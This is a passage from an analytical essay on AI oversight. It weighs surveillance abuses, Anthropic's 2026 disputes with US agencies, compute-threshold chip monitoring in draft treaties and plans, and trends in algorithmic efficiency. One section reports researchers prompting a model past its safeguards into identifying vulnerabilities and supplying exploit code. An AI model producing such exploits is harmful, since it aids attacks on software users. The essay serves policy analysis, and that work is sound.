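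Iraq often accused the inspectors of spying, and this was partly true. UNSCOM had intercepted Iraqi communications, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system and listened to Iraqi military communications for nearly three years, without the commission's knowledge. American officials said that their help served the inspections. But the same communications could reveal how Saddam Hussein's security forces worked, which was valuable to the United States because it wanted to remove him.

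UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq admitted no more until November 2002. The spying contributed to this by giving Iraq a strong argument against letting inspectors back, though Iraq had been resisting inspections all along. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff worked for the UN rather than on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade information for it.

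If rival states ever inspect each other's data centres, the Iraqi case may matter more for AI than the cases involving domestic critics. A state that suspects inspectors of spying has a reason to keep them out, and if it does, nobody learns whether it is complying.

### Do people censor themselves?

Chilling effects occur when people avoid lawful activity because they fear surveillance. The best-known studies of them followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by almost 30% right after the disclosures, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable change.

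Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and found that searches for the riskier terms fell relative to safer ones. This design is somewhat stronger because the safer terms show how searching would have changed anyway. Still, both studies rely on a single event, and news coverage of terrorism also changes from month to month.

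In an experiment published as *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants about government monitoring, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they thought most others disagreed with them, although the effect depended on whether they considered the surveillance justified. Random assignment makes the cause clearer than in the traffic studies, but Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do.

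The writers' organisation PEN America surveyed more than 500 American writers in 2013. Because of surveillance, 28% said they had curtailed or avoided social media, and 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. The writers chose whether to answer, so the worried ones were probably over-represented. Sören Preibusch, however, found in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) that public interest in privacy soon faded and that few people made lasting changes to protect themselves. That finding is compatible with the others, since someone can avoid a sensitive search without installing privacy software.

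Overall, the evidence supports an effect on sensitive subjects, but its size and duration are uncertain. This harm arises even if officials never misuse the data, so a promise not to look at the data can prevent it only if people believe the promise.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two disputes involving Anthropic in 2026 raised the question of political misuse in AI. They concerned the government's powers over the company more than monitoring data. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of the earlier dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

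US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

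Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law he cited defines this as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. It also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, much like the necessity step of the proportionality test. Hegseth made that finding, but Lin saw nothing in the record about which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

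The security case is that little about a large model can be verified. In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Government lawyers argued that models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, made a democratic argument that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Both arguments have merit, since a commander needs to know that a tool will work, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

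There is also a substantial case that the designation was punishment. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech and permanently barred the administration from enforcing them, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

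On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a narrower case, upholding by two votes to one a designation made under another law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably will.

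Security explains some of the measures better than others. The Pentagon may keep any supplier's product out of its weapons systems, including Claude, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose another supplier. A ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic is much harder to explain, because a contractor that uses Claude to write advertisements does not endanger a weapons system. The threat of a cut-off also pressured Anthropic to drop its objection to mass surveillance, and that objection is itself a safeguard against political misuse.

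### The block on Claude Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos was the more dangerous because it could be used for advanced cyberattacks. Fable was a version for the general public with safeguards meant to block such use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

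Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around those safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* traces the order to an Amazon report, in which researchers prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said the government's letter contained no details of the security concern.

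Two weeks later, the department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The company trained a new filter against the reported technique. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it also promised to give the government future frontier models for testing before release.

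If the motive was safety, the government did roughly what a cautious regulator should do. Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous for broad release, someone had found a gap in Fable's safeguards, and the government restored access after the company addressed it. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

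On the political reading, the administration was punishing a company it already disliked. The order came less than four months after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and several of his advisers had publicly attacked its executives. The company had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Anthropic claimed that rival models had the same abilities. If so, singling out Anthropic looks like selective enforcement, but the company had an obvious interest in making that claim.

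Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who has criticised its treatment of Anthropic, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" or "extreme national-security hawkery". The public evidence does not settle the question. It would help to know whether officials tested competing models for the same weakness and what they did with the results. Without published reasons, outsiders may be unable to tell a sincere safety order from an act of revenge. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

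### What carries over to AI

Vague categories made much of this misuse easier. Officials could stretch "subversion", "foreign influence" or "terrorist financing" to cover people they disliked, and they may now be stretching "supply chain risk" in the same way. A rule based on a number, such as a compute threshold, is harder to stretch, though someone must still decide whom to investigate for breaking it. Secrecy also made misuse easier. King could not challenge wiretaps he did not know about, and outsiders discovered the worst abuses years after they began.

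These cases show that a legitimate purpose is not enough protection, and that even UN inspectors and an organisation with a written ban on political activity can end up serving one government's aims. They do not show how often monitoring leads to misuse, because systems that run for decades without scandal attract little attention, and any undiscovered misuse is missing too.

Some misuse should be harder with AI oversight. Its main targets would be a small number of rich companies that know they are under inspection and can afford lawyers. Anthropic sued within a week of its formal designation, whereas a small Ugandan charity with a frozen bank account may be unable to pay for a lawsuit. A register of chips also contains far less information about individuals than the FBI's files did.

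Other differences make misuse more dangerous. So many people depend on a few AI models that one order to a single company can affect hundreds of millions of people. AI can also read conversations on a scale that would have required a huge number of FBI agents. Governments also want things from the companies they would oversee. The Pentagon, for example, was Anthropic's customer, and a government that can approve a company's models while negotiating to buy them has leverage that no contract would give it.

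Collecting less data, or encrypting it, mainly protects against officials who would use it to look into their critics. It does not stop selective enforcement, ideological conditions or cut-offs, which don't require private information. An official who knows only how many chips a company owns can still refuse it a licence because its chief executive criticised the president. Preventing that requires rules that apply equally to every company, published reasons for decisions and a quick appeal to an independent reviewer.

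## How much computing hardware would need watching

A register of AI chips contains little information about individuals, so it is a natural starting point for monitoring AI with as little intrusion as possible. People disagree about how much hardware it would have to cover. For most models, the 2023 US order required reports only on training runs that would keep about 100,000 chips busy for a month. One draft treaty would require owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 chips.

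### Why start with chips

Chips are easier to find, count and withhold than data or algorithms, partly because so few companies make them. According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chip design, and these are the main kind of AI chip. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new AI chips before anyone bought them. A United Nations advisory brief (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify.

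Governments have had less success controlling ideas. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled researchers are hard to count, and Sastry and colleagues think privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit what a government may do about them. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than running a finished one. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, and if a government regulated only the use of finished models, a thief or a hostile state could still run one secretly.

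Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A monitoring system could therefore, in principle, exclude nearly every computer in the world.

Chip monitoring is suited to dangers from very large general-purpose models but misses some others. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A model for designing viruses that used as little computing would be hard to detect. Researchers have also removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one chip and $200, which a register of data centres would not have revealed.

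### The limits Sastry and colleagues put on their proposal

To reduce the risks of governing AI through compute, Sastry and colleagues suggest five guardrails:

- Leave out consumer hardware and chips that are not for AI.
- Collect as little private information as possible. A cloud company might check the identity only of customers who buy very large amounts of AI compute.
- Use controls on compute only against harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.
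- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, and loosen them when they are too strict as well as tightening them when they are too lax.
- Write safeguards into law, such as limits on what regulators may ask for and from whom, public comment on new rules, and protection for whistleblowers.

The first guardrail does the most to keep monitoring narrow, but how much it protects people depends on the threshold. Sastry and colleagues illustrate it with the main threshold in the 2023 US order, 10^26 FLOP, and note that no individual, university lab or start-up would operate at that scale. Later proposals have used much lower thresholds, some of which would cover universities and start-ups.

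### MIRI's draft treaty

In May 2025, MIRI's technical governance team asked how little compute would need monitoring during a Halt. The team offered numbers that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The team wants to keep the risk of human extinction from superintelligence low, and considers even a 10% chance unacceptable. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

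The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval. The developer must show inspectors all its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing, and the treaty's technical body may monitor the run.
- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, apart from exceptions the technical body may grant, for example for medical technology.

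A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of them already exceed the main limit and have public weights.

To enforce these limits, states would have to know where the chips are. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on a task. A laboratory could keep two standard servers with eight H100s each, but a third server in the same building would put it over the threshold. States would have 120 days to register all such clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

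The treaty would leave the chips under private ownership. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need more study. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it is below the level at which they expect danger with mid-2025 algorithms and leaves a margin for better ones. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

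The 16-chip line is partly a practical compromise, because a lower line might be safer in theory but would be nearly unenforceable. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### From FLOP to machines

The thresholds are easier to judge as numbers of machines. An H100 can in theory perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. Suppose that it manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the maximum. Then:

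> days of training = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

Sixteen chips together perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days for the same run because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency. The table uses the lower speed and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Training compute | H100s needed | Cost of renting them | Rules that use this line |
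|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 16 for 18 days | $14,000 | MIRI's draft requires approval above it |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 for 29 days | $140,000 | MIRI's draft bans further training of older models above it; the 2023 US order required reports on biological models above it |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 for 29 days | $1.4 million | MIRI's draft bans new runs above it |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 for 29 days | $14 million | The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above it pose systemic risk |
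| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 for 29 days | $140 million | The 2023 US order required reports on models above it |

Buying 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford, but renting them for 18 days costs about as much as a used car. Scher and colleagues are probably right that hobbyists would not cross the lowest threshold by accident. But many university groups and small start-ups would cross it on purpose, and would then need written permission from two governments. A threshold of 10^24 would affect mostly well-funded companies, and one of 10^26 only the richest developers and states.

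The higher thresholds identify models for scrutiny and don't ban anything. The EU uses 10^25 to pick out models that might seriously affect public health, safety or fundamental rights across its market. The US order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26 to learn about models that might threaten national security, the economy or public health. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, argues that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers a closer look, because compute is only a rough guide to how harmful a model may be. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than the American one largely because a ban meant to prevent extinction can't let small dangerous models through, whereas a filter can if other rules cover them.

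A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as hardware gets cheaper. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that wanted to watch only the few most advanced developers would have to keep raising the threshold, while one concerned with a fixed level of danger might have to lower it as algorithms improve.

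The laws also need much less hardware monitoring than the draft treaty. Under the EU and US rules, a developer reports its own training run, and a regulator can usually punish a domestic company that lies. States that distrust each other need a way to find runs that nobody reported.

The 16-chip line makes sense for that purpose. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or two years under Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions. But someone who secretly linked about sixty such clusters could reach it in a month, so the draft forbids linking small clusters. It also asks states to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales, which the commentary applies to sales of more than one H100-equivalent. People who own too few chips to declare them could therefore still appear in sales records.

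States could limit the intrusion by starting with the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest one possible schedule in which owners declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Since five companies own most of the world's AI compute, the first stages would cover most of the hardware and affect few owners. The later stages would involve far more owners, including universities, but cover much less compute, so they need a stronger justification. But a slow schedule gives a dishonest state time to hide chips.

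### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different plan in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They let AI development continue under a shared ceiling that rises over time, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop it, possibly for decades.

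Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes its rules for chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattacks, and those that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips remotely.

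The plan aims to keep low the risk that someone builds an AI humans cannot control, and the risk that one company or government gets far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Both risks depend on whether a state could secretly break the agreement, so the plan tries to locate as many existing chips as possible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters estimate that sales records and the visibility of large data centres would let the two countries find 98.5% of these chips. The countries would then move them to sites that each side can inspect.

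The other 1.5% is a lot of computing power. If a country has a million H100-equivalents and hides 1.5% of them, those 15,000 chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days and 10^26 in a little over six months. For MIRI this would be a serious breach. The AI Futures Project tolerates it because it calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the plan is to solve the main safety problems before then.

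The amount of monitoring needed depends partly on how long an agreement has to last. A country that needs ten years of safety can leave some chips unfound, but one that wants a halt of several decades has a stronger reason to look for them. This argument relies heavily on the 98.5% figure, which is still a forecast because no government has tried such a search.

### Phones and laptops

Monitoring would become far more intrusive if people could train dangerous models on ordinary devices. Plan A estimates, as Alexander reports it, that a single frontier training run would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. A government might conceivably commandeer that many machines, but not in secret. The largest successful run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips in several locations. Small chips work badly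 together because they have little memory and exchange data slowly.

This is a good reason to leave phones and laptops out of a monitoring system, at least for now. The estimate is less reassuring under MIRI's much lower limit. If a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^24 would need a hundredth as many devices, or 0.05 to 0.1% of the world's total. That is still millions of machines, and slow home internet connections would remain an obstacle, but such a run is harder to rule out than one that needs a tenth of all the devices on Earth. Gaming computers are a more realistic concern than phones because their graphics chips resemble AI chips. Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental reason why someone could not train a model on many linked gaming chips, though it would be inefficient.

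Plan A would stop exempting consumer hardware if production were heading for about twice its current level, which it would reach in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. The plan suggests limiting production with tradable permits, redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or both. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, and he is right that a tax or a redesign is less intrusive than checking what people do on their computers. Still, governments would be deciding what ordinary people's computers can do, which goes well beyond inspecting data centres.

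### Are chip rules like the rules for Xanax?

Some critics called Plan A a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that its rules resemble the American system for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and prove that they are secure. He writes that the system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but has not turned the country into a dystopia.

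He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how strictly they are regulated. The estimates behind those figures vary widely. His own was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

The comparison is a strong answer to the fear of mass surveillance, and in one respect it understates his case. The rules for medicines reach individual patients, because pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors throughout the state can search. Plan A's chip rules would reach no further than the data centre, so they would create no record of a person who asks a chatbot about an illness. The plan separately calls for AI companies not to retain consumers' conversations.

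The comparison is weaker on enforcement. Alexander points out that the ban on cocaine led to violent raids, street searches and drug cartels. Those harms arose because many people wanted a product they could not legally buy, not because a few factories had to register. Far fewer people would want an illegal data centre, and it is much harder to hide than cocaine. But those few might be governments or rich companies, and the authorities might try very hard to stop them. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would let states disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions failed.

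It also leaves out the power that regulation gives a government over the companies it regulates. Shutting down a Xanax factory interrupts the supply of a medicine, but an official who can shut down an AI company's chips can cut off a product that millions of people use to write, do research and discuss politics, and can threaten to do so while negotiating about something else. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how useful such a threat can be. Plan A is meant to limit the danger by spreading compute among perhaps ten strong companies in several countries. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

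### What the January 2026 export rule requires

Alexander also argues that Plan A's critics are inconsistent. He lists five strict controls on AI chips and says the Trump administration quietly enacted all of them in January 2026, with no outcry about dystopia. On his account, chipmakers must now:

- verify their customers' identities as a bank would
- prove that those customers verify their own customers
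- certify that customers will not disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the government
- certify the physical security of their customers' customers
- have a laboratory test every chip.

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), supports part of this. A company that wants to export the chips must describe how the recipient screens its own customers and list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. If the recipient rents out computing power, the rule is somewhat stricter than a requirement to inform the government, because the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless the bureau approves.

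The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security, but not that of the recipient's customers. An independent American laboratory must review every shipment, but it may test a representative sample instead of every chip.

The larger problem is the rule's purpose, which is to loosen controls on exports to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The government used to refuse such exports by default, and now it considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in its announcement that permitting these sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Several of the conditions protect American buyers, including one that caps exports to China at half the computing power sold for use in the United States.

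Unlike the rule, Plan A would place duties on an American company that buys chips for a data centre in Ohio. People who paid no attention to a rule about selling to a rival country can therefore consistently object to a register of every large buyer at home. Alexander's argument is stronger if he means only that the government already traces chips through several layers of customers.

That tracing is expanding. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a temporary rule to limit foreign countries' use of advanced chips through data centres elsewhere (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

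The January rule also gives officials a lot of discretion. The bureau may withdraw a testing laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason", and exporters that use the laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. The bureau issued the rule without inviting public comment, because export-control law exempts it from the usual procedure. Sastry and colleagues recommend public comment as a safeguard. A domestic chip register would need it more than an export rule does, since officials could use the register against companies in their own country.

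## Whether monitoring must grow until it covers everyone

A register of AI chips affects few people as long as a dangerous model takes many chips to train. If that number keeps falling, a government that wants the same protection has to watch ever smaller owners, and in the end anyone with a good computer. Some writers conclude that keeping the risk from AI low would eventually require watching everyone. Their reasoning has five premises:

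- At some point, AI will let one person or a small group cause a catastrophe.
- Building such an AI will keep getting cheaper, until ordinary computers are enough.
- Some people will build or use it even if that is illegal.
- No defence will limit the damage, so someone must stop them beforehand.
- Nobody can stop them beforehand without watching everybody.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The general form of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

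Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but other people would rediscover the method and some would hide the materials. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance and harsh punishments.

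Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone abhors, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

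Threats of punishment don't deter the few people who want destruction, so Bostrom considers catching them before they act. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP if the price were about $140 per person per year. He thinks technology might make that price possible, but he doesn't estimate the cost of an actual system.

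Bostrom does not go so far as to propose the panopticon, though critics sometimes treat it as his plan. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis is one reason to want stronger surveillance and global governance, and he declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers, which include helping despots survive rebellions. After a reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected, the critic who wrote it conceded this point.

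Still, Bostrom seriously considers a radical option, in which a state builds the surveillance system in advance and leaves it mostly unused, because a threat might give only hours or days of warning. He admits that this too might make oppression more likely. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone looking for unnoticed benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for unnoticed harms. A standby system is a good example, because the government that builds it can't choose which later government will switch it on.

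Whether this applies to AI depends on whether its ingredients are scarce like uranium or common like glass. For now, advanced AI chips are more like uranium, because they are scarce and expensive and only a few factories make them. Bostrom also describes narrower measures for such cases, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping in advance which technologies are dangerous, which would help governments aim such measures.

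### Would an indefinite pause need a police state?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) made a similar argument about an indefinite pause on advanced AI. Based on one estimate of how much the human brain computes, he thought about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train an AI with human abilities. That much computing already cost only about $1 million, and the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade.

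Algorithms were improving even faster, largely through small experiments and openly shared ideas. To stop that, governments would need worldwide monitoring and police powers over what most people regard as free speech. Countries would also be tempted to cheat, because AI could make them enormously rich, and governments have not even managed to eliminate tax havens. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could plausibly make a pause last more than a few decades. He would prefer even that to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but did not think the evidence for one was nearly strong enough.

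Some critics replied that countries would abandon a pause long before they accepted such a state. Matthew Barnett answered that this was still a reason not to campaign for an indefinite pause, since the pause would fail. Others thought strong norms, treaties and control of the chip supply could be enough, especially if regulators got better at telling dangerous computing from harmless computing.

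The people a pause has to stop also differ from the ones Bostrom worries about. Most people who would break a pause want money or prestige, and fines, prison and the loss of a career deter such people, which makes the problem easier. But more people might try, because someone could build a dangerous AI without intending any harm.

The brain estimate also gives less support to the police-state conclusion than it seems to. A gaming computer that trains models at a tenth of the speed of an H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If dangerous AI always took that much computing, governments could leave home computers alone for decades. The conclusion requires algorithms that learn with far less computing than a brain uses. Matthew Barnett sees little reason why such algorithms could not exist, and he may be right, but the brain is not evidence that they can.

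### How fast is AI getting cheaper to build?

The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered the years 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold each year. If that continues:

> compute needed after *n* years = compute needed now ÷ 3^*n*

Four years of progress divides the compute requirement by 81, so a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take about 1.2 × 10^22. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires no permission below 10^22. Hardware prices also fall by a factor of about 1.3 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Over four years, the two trends together would cut the cost of renting the chips from $1.4 million to about $6,000.

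The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s undeclared. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take, after four years of progress, to train a model that requires 10^24 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after four years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| 1.6 times | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 months |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 weeks |
| 10 times | 10^20 FLOP | 4 hours |

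Researchers have defended every rate in the table except zero. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year if the training data and model size stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of using open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10, but its individual results range from 2 to 400, and it warns that the method is unreliable. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds 16 to 60 for recent models and forecasts about 20 for the following year.

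Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In October 2026, Tadepalli found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

The high figures may not apply during a halt. They measure how little compute developers need to match abilities that some model already has, for example by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If a halt prevented developers from training stronger models, they could not distil new abilities from them, although they could still distil from existing models.

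Small developers may also benefit less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates an advantage of over 20,000 times at 10^23 FLOP.

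That is reassuring about very small computers, but less so about the draft treaty's limits, which lie at the large end of this range. Ho calculates that the gain at 10^23 FLOP is still about 2.2 times a year, which would shrink the compute requirement a hundredfold in about six years instead of four. The extrapolation is also bold, since the largest experiment used 10^18 FLOP.

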